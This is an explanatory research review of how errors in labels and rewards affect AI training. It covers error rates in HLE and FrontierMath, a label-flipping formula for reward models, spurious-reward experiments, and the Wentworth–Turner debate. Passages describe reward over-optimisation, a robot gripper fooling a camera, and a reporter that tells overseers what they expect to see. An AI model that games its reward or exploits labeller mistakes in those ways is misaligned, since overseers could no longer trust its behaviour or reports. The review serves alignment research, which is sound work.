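Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) was a much harder case. Its 2,500 questions came from nearly 1,000 specialists, who competed for a $500,000 prize pool and had to supply a worked solution with every question. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that a question went forward only if leading models failed it. Reviewers with graduate degrees then judged whether it met the guidelines, but the organisers didn't expect them to verify every solution in full.

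Selecting questions that models fail also selects questions with wrong answer keys, since a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, which yielded about 13,000 questions that the models failed. At a hypothetical error rate of 2 per cent, 70,000 questions would include 1,400 with wrong keys, and if all of those got through, they would make up 11 per cent of the 13,000. Some of the attempts may have been at the same question, but the filter would raise the share of wrong keys whatever the starting rate.

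The organisers had students from top US universities fully solve a sample of 200 questions, removed or revised questions with similar faults, then repeated the exercise on another 200. They put the final rate of expert disagreement at 15.4 per cent. For biology, chemistry and health, a separate review with several experts per question found a rate of about 18 per cent, or 25 per cent when one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientific research, put the figure for biology and chemistry at about 29 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

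Part of the difference between these figures comes from mistakes by auditors. The organisers describe cases in which only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that was essential to confirming the answer. A lone dissenter may not have read the relevant paper, but a whole panel could also agree on the wrong verdict if none of its members had read it.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang et al., 2026) is a review of all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts examined each question, several models attempted it eight times, and internal experts made the decision. When a question seemed fixable, two teams independently proposed corrections. Of the 2,500 questions, 668 were kept as released, 1,143 needed revision, and 689 remained uncertain.

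Not all of the 73 per cent were label errors, because some revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scoring, and "uncertain" includes questions that may be fine. The models' scores provide an estimate of the share of questions whose wording or answer changed. On the text-only questions, GPT-5.2 gained 10 percentage points overall and 38 points on the changed questions. If the whole gain came from those questions, they made up about 26 per cent of the set, and most of the other models' scores imply nearly the same share. That is close to FutureHouse's figure and well above the organisers' 15.4 per cent. It might be somewhat too high as an error rate, because the reviewers used models' answers as evidence, which could have biased close decisions towards the answers models tend to give.

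Some of the corrections are debatable. One question described a technique in which one model proposes words and another accepts or rejects them, and asked what fraction of proposals is accepted if both are the same model. The original answer was "less than 1", because the two steps use slightly different calculations on a graphics chip. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is correct for the algorithm in theory. An engineer who measured the rate on a real machine might well agree with the original answer.

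### FrontierMath

FrontierMath contained many errors, even though it had only 350 problems, expert mathematicians wrote and vetted them, and the answers are definite objects that a program can check. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that most of the flags were probably valid. After a human review, Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* says that it addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

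The final figure may be higher than the first because it includes less serious errors. The problems had been used to measure the leading models for well over a year. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days, so few people had both the ability and a reason to solve them all again. AI systems made that practical. As with ImageNet, many faults became visible only once there was a checker that could match the original labellers, and finding the remaining faults may require a better one.

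HLE and FrontierMath consist of questions chosen for difficulty, so their error rates are poor predictions for ordinary labelling. A trainer telling diamonds from chairs should be wrong far less than 42 per cent of the time. But the rates do show that errors can occur even when a set is small, experts write it and each question has a definite right answer.

### Why variety raises the error rate

Different kinds of examples have different kinds of errors. Zhai and colleagues classified the defects in the HLE questions they revised, and the most common defect in the problem statement depended on the subject. In computer science, 95 per cent of these defects were faults of notation or formatting. In physics, the most common defect was ambiguous or contradictory wording (57 per cent), and in biology and medicine it was false premises (33 per cent). Someone who proofreads notation won't notice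 a false premise about medicine, so each added subject needs another kind of checker.

A varied set also includes cases that the labelling instructions weren't written for. "Label diamonds" is a sufficient instruction for polished stones and chairs. Once the set includes laboratory-grown stones, photographs, diamond dust and a diamond inside a sealed box, the designers need to decide how to label each, and the labellers need to remember those decisions. A few hard cases can account for most of the errors. If 10 per cent of examples are unusual, and labellers get 5 per cent of those and 0.1 per cent of the routine ones wrong, the overall error rate is 0.59 per cent, about six times the routine rate.

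Random audits are also bad at finding errors in rare kinds of example. Suppose a set of 100,000 stones includes 100 zirconias, all mislabelled. An auditor who samples 1,000 labels will see one zirconia on average, and has a 37 per cent chance of seeing none. Sampling each kind separately solves this, but only for kinds that the designers thought to list.

Designers need varied examples, such as Turner's sapphire, to rule out concepts like "gems". The most useful ones resemble diamonds in every respect except the one that matters, and these are also the ones labellers are most likely to mislabel.

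### Dropping the hard cases

The easiest way to make a set more accurate is to remove whatever the experts can't settle. Leaving aside the photographs, Vendrow and colleagues dropped 310 questions and corrected only 26. This was reasonable because they wanted every remaining mistake to come from the model, but it made coverage uneven. They kept 98.5 per cent of the logic puzzles and 41 per cent of the questions about photographs. One rejected photograph question asked whether a baby had socks on, which the picture didn't show.

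*HLE-Verified* keeps the 689 uncertain questions as a separate group, each with a note of the expertise needed to resolve it. The researchers attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they could reliably judge correctness. A far larger share of the humanities and engineering questions therefore ended up in the uncertain group, regardless of their original quality. The settled questions alone would make a more accurate exam but cover a narrower range of subjects.

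For training, the missing cases can matter more than the errors would have. If 950 of 1,000 stones are easy to label and the other 50 are zirconias that divide the labellers, dropping every disputed stone might leave 950 perfect labels. But "approach diamonds" and "approach clear, sparkling stones" would both fit all 950, because only the dropped stones distinguished the two rules. The error-free set would no longer specify which rule the designers wanted.

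They could instead pay for a laboratory test of the 50 disputed stones. This keeps both accuracy and coverage, and costs little if the hard cases are few and a better test exists. Neither condition is guaranteed for other targets.

### A stone, a proof and a value

For a physical kind such as diamond, an instrument can distinguish stones that a labeller can't tell apart by sight, but instruments also make errors. A common jeweller's tester measures how well a stone conducts heat, which separates diamond from cubic zirconia but can misidentify moissanite as diamond. A laboratory can then use another method with different weaknesses, and the two methods are unlikely to fail on the same stone.

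If the designers choose the objects themselves, they can also test 100 stones thoroughly, mark them, use each in thousands of training scenes, and label each scene from a record of what they put there. Mistakes are still possible if someone puts the wrong stone in a scene, or if the label concerns whether the agent approached the stone rather than what the stone is, but a few people could check for these. Wentworth's concession about diamonds looks right for sets like this. The remaining difficulty is whether the chosen objects are varied enough.

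A formal check moves the risk of error from the labels to the specification. Lean is a programming language that can be used to check mathematical proofs step by step. Epoch AI explained, when it announced a set of 68 problems stated in Lean, that a proof that passes is sound as long as the problem is stated correctly. Fifty of the statements came from an existing Google project. Epoch had AI write the other 18, and cautioned that its staff are not Lean experts and that errors may exist. Such errors can be subtle. For example, Lean evaluates 3 − 5 as 0 if the numbers are declared as natural numbers, so a statement that uses the wrong type of number may be easy to prove for reasons unrelated to the original problem.

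Checking 68 statements is far less work than checking every proof that models submit. But if each statement had a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that all 68 were right would be only about one half, and every proof of a misstated problem would get a misleading label. As the audits of SWE-bench found, software tests are weaker specifications than Lean statements because they check a program's behaviour only on the cases that someone wrote down.

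Human values have no measuring instrument and no agreed specification. Designers can write a specification, such as "never reveal a user's password", and labels can then be nearly as accurate as those for a formal task. The more of a value they specify this way, the more the difficulty becomes whether the rules match what they meant. If they rely on people's judgement instead, the auditor is also relying on judgement, and a disagreement between auditor and labeller doesn't show who is wrong. Even for HLE, whose questions were supposed to have one definite answer, the estimated error rate varied from 18 to 25 per cent depending on how reviewers' dissent was counted. Supporting a claim that fewer than 1 in 100,000 labels about helpfulness are wrong would require a standard much more precise than people's agreement on how to apply it.

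If the public has authority over the question, as in one of Coyne's three roles for labellers, the labels would be nearly error-free by definition. This would not help designers much if they wanted the system to learn what is good for people rather than what a sample of them chose.

### How many labels the designers need

A small set is much easier to perfect. Turner imagined giving between 50 and 1,000 labels by watching whether the agent approached an object. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, there is a 95 per cent chance that all 50 labels are correct. Checking 1,000 labels for ten minutes each would take one person about 167 hours, or a month of full-time work. At that pace, checking the million preference pairs in Tülu 3 would take more than 80 working years.

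Whether 1,000 labels could be enough depends on what the system knows already. Turner's AI already has a concept of diamond, so the labels only have to pick it out from others. A standard result in learning theory gives an idea of the number. Suppose the target is one of a million candidate rules, and the learner adopts any rule that fits every label. A rule that is wrong on more than 1 per cent of examples fits n correct labels with probability at most 0.99^n. The chance that any such rule survives is therefore at most

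1,000,000 × 0.99^n

which falls below 5 per cent at about 1,700 labels. A billion candidate rules would require only about 700 more labels, so the number of possible concepts matters surprisingly little. The accuracy required matters more. Limiting the learned rule to one mistake in 1,000 examples takes about 17,000 labels.

Neural networks don't choose from a list of rules, so these numbers are only a guide. The guarantee also covers only examples like those in training. If zirconias make up half a per cent of the examples, a rule that gets every zirconia wrong can still meet the 1 per cent standard. To exclude that rule, the designers would have to deliberately add zirconias and every other kind of near miss they care about. If 1,000 labels are divided evenly among 200 kinds of object, each kind gets only five labels.

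The learner in this calculation also requires perfect labels, but a real network may not. The learner discards any rule that conflicts with a label, so a single wrong label would eliminate the target rule. Ordinary training makes many small adjustments, so one contrary label among a thousand need not outweigh the others.

Designers who use RLHF for a general assistant can't easily keep the set of labels small, because the assistant has to handle requests on any subject and, with online RLHF, labelling continues throughout training. They would have to keep the whole labelling process free of errors, on outputs that nobody had seen when the designers wrote the labelling instructions.

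## What random errors do to a reward model

Designers who can't keep a large set of labels free of errors need to know how those errors affect the reward model. Random errors are the easiest kind to analyse because a short formula describes their average effect on preference labels.

### The label-flipping formula

Suppose that labellers who never slipped would prefer answer A to answer B with probability P, and that slips reverse each label with probability e, whatever the answers are. A label for A then means either that the labeller preferred A and didn't slip, or that the labeller preferred B and did:

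observed rate for A = (1 − e) × P + e × (1 − P) = e + (1 − 2e) × P

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

observed rate − ½ = (1 − 2e) × (P − ½)

The slips therefore multiply A's lead over an even split by 1 − 2e. This factor is positive when e is below 0.5, so the better answer still wins on average. At 0.5 the labels carry no information, and above 0.5 they favour the worse answer.

When e is 0.25, a true rate of 90 per cent appears as 70 per cent, so A's lead falls from 40 points to 20. Detecting a lead half as large takes about four times as many labels, because the random variation in a percentage shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels. In general, the number of labels needed grows by roughly 1/(1 − 2e)²:

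| Flip rate e | A true 90% appears as | Bradley-Terry score difference | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 90% | 2.20 | 1× |
| **0.10** | 82% | 1.52 | 1.6× |
| **0.25** | 70% | 0.85 | 4× |
| **0.40** | 58% | 0.32 | 25× |
| **0.45** | 54% | 0.16 | 100× |
| **0.50** | 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

The last column is most accurate for close comparisons. Suppose a developer wants a majority vote to pick the better answer 99 per cent of the time. If the true rate is 60 per cent, this takes about 130 labels without slips and 540 when e is 0.25, about four times as many. If the true rate is 90 per cent, it takes 5 labels without slips and 31 when e is 0.25, about six times as many. The same reasoning applies to a reward model, which has to pool evidence from similar pairs because most preference pairs have only one label.

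Random errors shrink the score differences most for strong preferences. With e at 0.25, the observed rate can't exceed 75 per cent, so the labels on a pair can't support a score difference above 1.10, however bad the losing answer is. The flipped labels also stop fitting the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Suppose that, before errors, A beats B and B beats C 90 per cent of the time each. The two observed gaps of 0.85 add up to 1.69, but the labels comparing A with C support a gap of only 1.07. If each comparison is equally common, the reward model's fitted gap between A and C falls between those two values, and it still ranks the three answers correctly.

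### When the flip rate depends on the example

The formula assumes that every pair has the same flip rate and that slips are independent. To recover the right ranking, the reward model also needs enough labels and the flexibility to fit them. The assumption of a uniform flip rate is the least likely to hold.

Suppose labellers reverse 5 per cent of the labels on two thirds of the pairs and 65 per cent on the remaining third. The average error rate is still 25 per cent. But on that third, an answer that should be preferred in 90 per cent of labels is preferred in only 38 per cent, so the errors are systematic and the reward model learns to prefer the worse answer.

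A reward model can rank answers wrongly even if most labels on every kind of pair are right. Suppose careful labellers would choose the friendlier of two otherwise equal answers 90 per cent of the time, and the more accurate one 95 per cent of the time. Friendliness is then worth 2.20 points and accuracy 2.94, so an accurate but cold answer should beat a friendly but wrong one. But accuracy is harder to check, so suppose real labellers reverse 40 per cent of the accuracy labels and 5 per cent of the friendliness labels. They then choose the more accurate answer 59 per cent of the time and the friendlier one 86 per cent of the time, which makes accuracy worth 0.36 points and friendliness 1.82. The reward model now scores the friendly but wrong answer 1.45 points higher.

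### Reward models trained on noisy labels

Experiments with deliberately corrupted labels broadly agree with the formula. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped labels at random in four public preference datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30 per cent of the labels flipped, the models kept between 78.9 and 95.4 per cent of their best test accuracy.

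By the formula, flipping 30 per cent of the labels is roughly like discarding 84 per cent of the data. That may do little harm if a dataset has more labels than the model needs. Shen and colleagues found that some models needed only 10 to 25 per cent of HH-RLHF to reach 95 per cent of their full accuracy. But the largest drop was also on HH-RLHF, for one of the 7-billion-parameter models, so spare labels can't be the whole explanation. Shen and colleagues suspect that HH-RLHF contained more errors to begin with. If 20 per cent of a dataset's labels are already wrong, flipping 30 per cent at random leaves 38 per cent wrong.

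The percentages also understate the loss, because guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy. If a model's best accuracy was 70 per cent and it kept 78.9 per cent of that, it would be right 55 per cent of the time and would have lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

The flips affected confidence more consistently than accuracy. As the flip rate rose, the probability that the reward models assigned to the better response moved towards one half, consistent with the shrinking score differences in the table. Calibration error, the average gap between the probabilities a model assigns and how often it is right, fell from 0.183 to 0.086 on one dataset. Calibration improved only because the model had been overconfident before. A model that gave every response a 50 per cent chance of winning would have no calibration error, but it would be useless for choosing between responses.

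More recently, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on HelpSteer2. Its labels have seven levels, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". They replaced a share of the labels with random draws from the seven levels and tested each model on RewardBench:

| Labels replaced at random | Equivalent flip rate | RewardBench accuracy |
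|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 0% | 84.3% |
| **25%** | 12.5% | 80.4% |
| **50%** | 25% | 75.7% |
| **75%** | 37.5% | 72.2% |
| **100%** | 50% | 53.2% |

Each figure in the middle column is half the share of labels replaced, because a random label is as likely to be right as wrong. Replacing three quarters of the labels therefore still leaves some signal, and the model learned from it.

Afsharrad and colleagues also shifted labels up or down by one level. Accuracy was 84.6 per cent even when they shifted every label. This is a much milder test, because a one-level shift can turn a slight preference into a tie but can never reverse the winner. Small differences in these results probably mean little. For example, the model trained entirely on random labels scored 66.8 per cent on the reasoning questions, higher than the model with half its labels replaced, which scored 61.9 per cent.

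### How noise reaches the policy

Reward-model accuracy doesn't show how well a policy will perform. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) measured how label errors affect policies on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying as a helpful assistant. The researchers treated a large reward model's preferences as the correct labels. A smaller language model wrote eight responses to each prompt, which were grouped into four pairs and labelled by the reward model. The researchers then introduced errors at a chosen rate and trained the smaller model on the labels with DPO. They measured the win rate, which is how often the reward model scored the trained policy's response above the starting model's.

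When fewer than 30 per cent of the labels were wrong, each additional 10 percentage points of errors lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40 per cent, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly when 45 per cent of the labels were wrong, but at 50 per cent it made the policy worse than the starting model.

The formula probably explains this acceleration. A set of 100,000 labels with a 10 per cent flip rate holds about as much information as 64,000 clean labels. At 30 per cent the equivalent is 16,000, at 40 per cent 4,000, and at 45 per cent only 1,000. The first errors should do little harm if the last few thousand labels in a large set add little information.

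Gao and colleagues tried three kinds of noise: labels flipped at a fixed rate, errors that were more common on close pairs, and random errors added to the score of each response. At the same overall error rate, all three did similar harm, so the researchers concluded that the rate matters more than the type. But none favoured responses with a feature such as length or confidence, so this conclusion doesn't extend to systematic errors.

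### Why test accuracy can hold up while the policy suffers

Test accuracy measures how often the better response gets the higher score, but not the size of the gap, which affects how strongly the policy changes. Under the exact solution for training with a distance penalty, with τ at 1, a score difference of 2.20 multiplies the odds of the better answer by 9. Flipping labels at a rate of 0.25 reduces the difference to 0.85, which multiplies the odds by only 2.3, although the reward model still ranks the pair correctly. The developer could restore the original effect by lowering τ to about 0.39, but that would also strengthen the effect of every mistake in the scores.

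Test accuracy also depends on which responses are in the test set. Suppose one response in 1,000 is junk that the reward model scores above everything else. This would affect about 0.2 per cent of randomly chosen test pairs, too few to notice in the accuracy figure. If the developer samples 100 responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, it has a 9.5 per cent chance of being junk. With 1,000 samples, the chance is 63 per cent. Reinforcement learning also moves the policy towards whatever scores highest, though it doesn't work by sampling in this way. When further training raises the score but makes the outputs worse, researchers call it reward over-optimisation.

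Random label errors can create these overrated responses by coincidence. Suppose an odd phrase appears in only five preference pairs, each time in the worse answer. With a flip rate of 0.25, there is a 10 per cent chance that at least three of the five labels are wrong, which would make the phrase look like a mark of quality. If the dataset contains 1,000 such rare features, about 100 of them will look good by accident. With a flip rate of 0.05, only about one will. Collecting more labels fixes this for common features, but a varied dataset will always have features that appear only a few times.

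A real reward model doesn't learn each feature separately, so it may ignore many of these coincidences or extend them to new cases. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) attribute over-optimisation to noisy labels combined with networks' reliance on shortcuts such as length and style.

The size of a reward model's mistakes matters too. Afsharrad and colleagues argue that large, confident mistakes are the most dangerous for reinforcement learning. They compared a standard Bradley-Terry reward model with one that used all seven levels of the HelpSteer2 labels. The standard model ranked 433 test pairs wrongly, by 3.8 points on average and by as much as 20. The seven-level model ranked 282 wrongly, by 0.5 points on average and never by more than about 2.5. The two averages may not be fully comparable, because the seven-level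 method includes a penalty that could shrink all its scores.

Random errors in the labels can also become systematic errors in a reward model's scores. If a trainer accidentally rewards an agent for turning round near a wall, the trainer probably won't repeat the mistake the next time the agent turns. But a reward model that has learned from the mistake will give the same high score every time, so the policy can learn to rely on it.

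This limits what developers can infer from experiments that add random errors directly to the policy's rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe several such experiments, in which a program checks mathematical answers or code. The learning signal then shrinks by a factor of

1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

which equals 1 − 2e when the two rates are the same. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards on 40 per cent of the questions, and the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent, against 75.9 per cent without errors. With half the questions reversed, it learned nothing.

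Random errors did more harm with other models and training methods. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 per cent of the rewards were reversed, although the formula predicts only slower learning. In another study, with a fixed amount of training and a penalty for moving away from the starting model, random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. Restoring a common limit on the size of each update recovered about 6 points in a short test, so some of the loss may come from the training method. The formula also treats false positives and false negatives as equally harmful, but false positives did more damage in experiments on code generation.

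### Models that improved under random rewards

At a flip rate of 0.5, the formula predicts that a model will learn nothing from its rewards. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found an apparent exception in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several responses to a question and reinforces those with above-average rewards. Each response had a 50 per cent chance of a reward, regardless of its content. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Rewarding only answers that matched wrong labels raised accuracy by 24.1 points.

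Most models outside the Qwen family improved little or got worse under these rewards. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct rewards worked clearly better on AIME 2025, a competition whose questions were written after the model's training data ended.

Shao and colleagues looked for a behaviour that the training might have strengthened. Before training, the model wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65 per cent of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. Those answers were correct 60.9 per cent of the time, and the others 28.0 per cent. Training with random rewards raised the share with code above 90 per cent. But the increase in code use can't account for the whole gain. If both accuracies had stayed the same, using code in every answer would have raised overall accuracy only from 49.4 to 60.9 per cent, which is about half of the improvement.

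In a 2026 revision of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the strengthening of such habits to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how much one update can change the probability of each word. With a typical limit of 20 per cent, a word with a probability of 0.05 can rise only to 0.06. A word with a probability of 0.9 has an upper limit of 1.08, which it can never reach because probabilities cannot exceed 1. Random updates can therefore favour words that were already likely. Shao and colleagues say the resulting gains do not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

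Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gain on MATH-500, but found that only correct rewards gave stable gains on newly generated calculations. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 per cent of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60 per cent of their text, while Llama3.1-8B could complete 3.8 per cent. Random rewards might then help the model retrieve memorised answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* also notes that the prompt format probably understated the untrained model's accuracy, so some of the gain may come from adapting to the format.

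*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports both parts of this explanation. It found signs of memorisation in Qwen models but not in Llama or OLMo. On LiveMathBench, a less contaminated test, the gain was marginal, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. This suggests the training had standardised how the model set out its answers.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both clipping bias and contamination as full explanations. It argues that the bias is too small to act as a useful signal, and reports gains in models outside the Qwen-Math family. According to the paper, clipping makes the model's responses less varied, which helps if the model already favours good responses but can also make it settle on poor ones. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open, because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

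All these explanations depend on what the model could do before training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tests this dependence more directly by comparing two versions of an OLMo-2 model trained on identical responses with identical random rewards. One version changed more than the other. In another experiment, the prompts were random strings of text, with or without an instruction to solve a maths problem. The instruction greatly changed the outcome, although the rewards contained no information about correctness in either case.

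Random rewards therefore can't teach a model which target the designers intended. If they strengthen existing habits, an agent might walk more reliably towards whatever it usually walked towards before training, whether that was diamonds or chairs.

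## The argument that a model learns the labelling process instead of the target

Random errors can weaken what a model learns or strengthen habits it already had, but only systematic errors can reliably teach it a different target. In 2022, John Wentworth argued that systematic errors would spoil Alex Turner's plan for training an AI to value diamonds, because the AI would learn how its labellers judge stones, including their mistakes. Turner disagreed, and so did Quintin Pope, who had worked with him on a theory of how rewards shape an agent's values.

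### Wentworth's argument

Wentworth thinks some concepts are natural abstractions, meaning that they summarise the information about a thing that matters far away from it. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), he uses the example of a tree, where the exact position of each molecule makes no noticeable difference to anything far away. An observer can therefore discard those details and keep a summary. Different learning systems should arrive at similar summaries, and neural networks trained only to predict data do develop simple internal representations of trees. If "diamond" is a natural abstraction, a network that has learned to predict the world should already represent it.

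Turner and Pope describe an agent's values as shards, which are influences on decisions that past rewards have strengthened and that become active in certain situations. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Turner gives the example of someone who wants pretzels only when near a bag of them. The agent Turner describes develops a diamond shard because rewards strengthen the link between seeing a diamond and approaching it.

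Wentworth's argument has five steps:

1. A large and varied set of labels contains errors.
2. Some of the errors follow a simple pattern.
3. An agent whose decisions fit that pattern earns more reward than one whose decisions track only the target.
4. Training strengthens whatever earns more reward.
5. When the pattern and the target later call for different actions, the pattern determines what the agent does.

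If the trainers reward the agent for approaching a convincing cubic zirconia, that reward fits the concept "diamond or anything that passes for one" but not "diamond". Wentworth thought training would therefore strengthen a shard based on the wider concept more than one based on diamonds. Cases that favour the narrower concept would be rarer and come only from random noise.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had made a similar point a few months earlier in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. He wrote that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the best explanation of their ratings must include those errors. He concluded that an AI that perfectly learned and maximised human ratings would kill the people giving them. This leaves open whether training on ratings produces such an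 AI, which is what Turner and Wentworth mostly disagreed about.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, contains a closely related problem, also about a diamond. An AI guards the diamond in a vault, and the designers train a second system, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They hope the reporter will translate the AI's internal information into plain answers, but they might instead get a "human simulator", which predicts what a person watching the cameras would answer. The two give the same answers as long as the cameras are reliable. If a thief has put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe. A single training example in which the labellers were wrong because of a misleading camera image would fit the human simulator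 and count against the translator.

### Whether the labels have to be perfect

Turner originally wrote that a rule based on seeing a diamond would "perfectly classify" the situations in which the agent should approach. After Wentworth's comment, he changed this to "strongly distinguish" and said his plan had never depended on perfection. He wanted an agent with a powerful diamond shard, and he didn't mind if it had other shards too.

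He also questioned what a perfect label would be. In his view, the best rewards are those that produce an agent that values diamonds, and giving one point for every approach to a real diamond might not be the best way to reward it. An "error" is then only a departure from the designers' proposed labelling scheme, and anyone who calls it fatal needs to explain how it affects the agent.

Turner claims that the strength of the learned value varies smoothly with the number of labelling errors. This is plausible for random errors but less convincing for systematic ones, which can all favour the same wrong concept.

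Turner's 50 to 1,000 labels are few enough for the designers to test every stone beforehand. This makes Wentworth's argument weaker for diamonds than for human values, where no test can identify the wrong labels.

### Distant causes and simple patterns

Pope objected that a labelling process is very hard to infer from its results. People don't usually end up wanting to activate their brain's reward circuitry, and they have to read neuroscience to discover that it exists, because noticing when they feel rewarded doesn't reveal it. When people guess at a hidden cause, they are often wrong, as in religions that blame natural disasters on an angry god. Pope expected such inferences to be just as hard for neural networks.

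Wentworth partly accepted this but answered that the agent doesn't have to understand the whole labelling process. It only has to pick up a simple regularity in the mistakes, as the simulated robot did when it learned to put its gripper between the ball and the camera. Similarly, people can come to like artificial sweeteners without knowing anything about how the brain rewards sugar.

Another reason Turner expected the agent to value diamonds rather than the labelling process is that it already has the diamond concept when the rewards begin, but has never seen its labellers at work. The easiest change should therefore be to connect "diamond" to the walking skills it learned by imitation. Wentworth replied that the agent has to build even the intended value, "approach diamonds", from parts. He compared such constructions to sentences in the agent's internal language, and asked whether any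 systematic error in the labels can also be expressed in a short sentence. Turner said he had already assumed that the agent would build its values this way.

A concept that includes good fakes may be as short as the intended one. Wentworth pointed out that diamonds and convincing fakes behave alike in many settings, such as jewellery, so a system might well group them together before it receives any reward.

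He thinks simple error patterns are also common in judgements about human values. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023), a dialogue with Eli Tyre, he described a day at a theme park when queueing took up 95 per cent of the time but only about 30 per cent of his memory of the day. Ratings collected afterwards would therefore give too little weight to queues. This error follows a simple pattern, in which people neglect long, dull stretches when they look back.

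### What a pattern is worth in bits

Neither side quantified how simple a pattern has to be. The following calculation is not theirs. It uses the principle of minimum description length, which favours the explanation that gives the shortest description of the data, counting the length of the explanation itself.

Suppose the target rule fits all but a fraction e of N labels. If the errors look random, the extra information needed to record them is about

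N × H(e) bits, where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

At an error rate of 1 per cent, H(e) is about 0.081. The errors therefore cost 81 bits with 1,000 labels and 808 bits with 10,000, which is roughly what it takes to list the wrong labels. A rule that predicted all the errors would remove this cost. It would give a shorter description overall as long as it added fewer bits to the target rule than it saved:

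| Number of labels | 0.1% wrong | 1% wrong | 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50** | 0.6 bits | 4 bits | 14 bits |
| **1,000** | 11 bits | 81 bits | 286 bits |
| **10,000** | 114 bits | 808 bits | 2,864 bits |
| **100,000** | 1,141 bits | 8,079 bits | 28,640 bits |

If the agent has a vocabulary of a million concepts, picking out one of them takes about 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is about a million. Adding "or a clear, sparkling stone" to the target rule might take two more concepts, or 40 bits. With 1 per cent of labels wrong, the longer rule's better fit to the labels offsets those 40 bits at about 500 labels, in the middle of Turner's range. But if the agent already has a single concept for things that pass as diamonds, it can use that concept in place of "diamond" without lengthening the rule. A single rewarded fake would then be enough to favour that concept over "diamond".

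A pattern can be worth learning even if it misses some of the errors. If 1 per cent of 10,000 labels are wrong, a pattern that explains nine tenths of the errors reduces the number of bits needed to specify them from 808 to 114, a saving of 694.

The saving grows with the number of labels, but the length of the pattern stays the same. *Bias in rationality is much worse than noise* illustrates this with a person whose answers would average $25 without bias but average $31.25 with it. An observer could attribute a few high answers to noise, but that becomes less plausible as the answers accumulate.

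Real networks don't minimise description length. Pope said that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network during training, will readily memorise exceptions to a simple rule instead of finding a more complicated rule that covers them. A network with billions of adjustable numbers can easily store 808 bits of exceptions. If it did, the errors might affect only the memorised examples, and the network would still apply the target rule to new stones. The calculation shows when a pattern is the shorter explanation, but only experiments can show whether networks learn the pattern or memorise the exceptions.

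### Errors that reward a fake

Turner asked Wentworth for a concrete example of a harmful error, and offered two of his own. In one, the trainer rewards 99 per cent of approaches to cut gems but only 90 per cent of approaches to uncut ones. Turner thought this would probably produce an agent that steered somewhat more strongly towards cut gems. In the other, a grumpy trainer gives 95 per cent of the rewards due in the first five minutes.

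Wentworth agreed that these errors were mostly harmless, but pointed out that both were missed rewards, or false negatives. He considered false positives much more dangerous, especially a reward for approaching a convincing fake. One reason is that an agent can exploit a false positive. An agent that undervalues uncut diamonds will still make diamonds, but one that values fakes as highly as diamonds will make fakes if it can produce ten of them with the resources needed for one diamond.

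The trainers could add fakes to the training scenes and penalise the agent for approaching them. Wentworth replied that this works only for fakes the trainers can recognise, and that its success depends on the ratio of correct to incorrect labels. Suppose the trainers show the agent 100 zirconias, penalise its approaches to the 90 they recognise, and reward its approaches to the other ten. A shard for clear, sparkling stones would get 90 penalties and ten rewards, so the fakes would weaken it. The concept that fits every label is now "diamonds and stones that fool these trainers". It takes longer to describe, so the agent is less likely to learn it, but it is closer to a description of the labelling process.

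Turner didn't think that rewarding a convincing fake would be dangerous. He expected the agent to value both diamonds and things that look like them. But many of its other rewards would come from tasks such as collecting diamonds in video games, and he thought the lookalike shard would have little influence there. He also expected a condition such as "naive people would see this as a diamond" to be fairly complex, and thought training would do little to strengthen it once the diamond shard was already leading the agent to most of the rewards.

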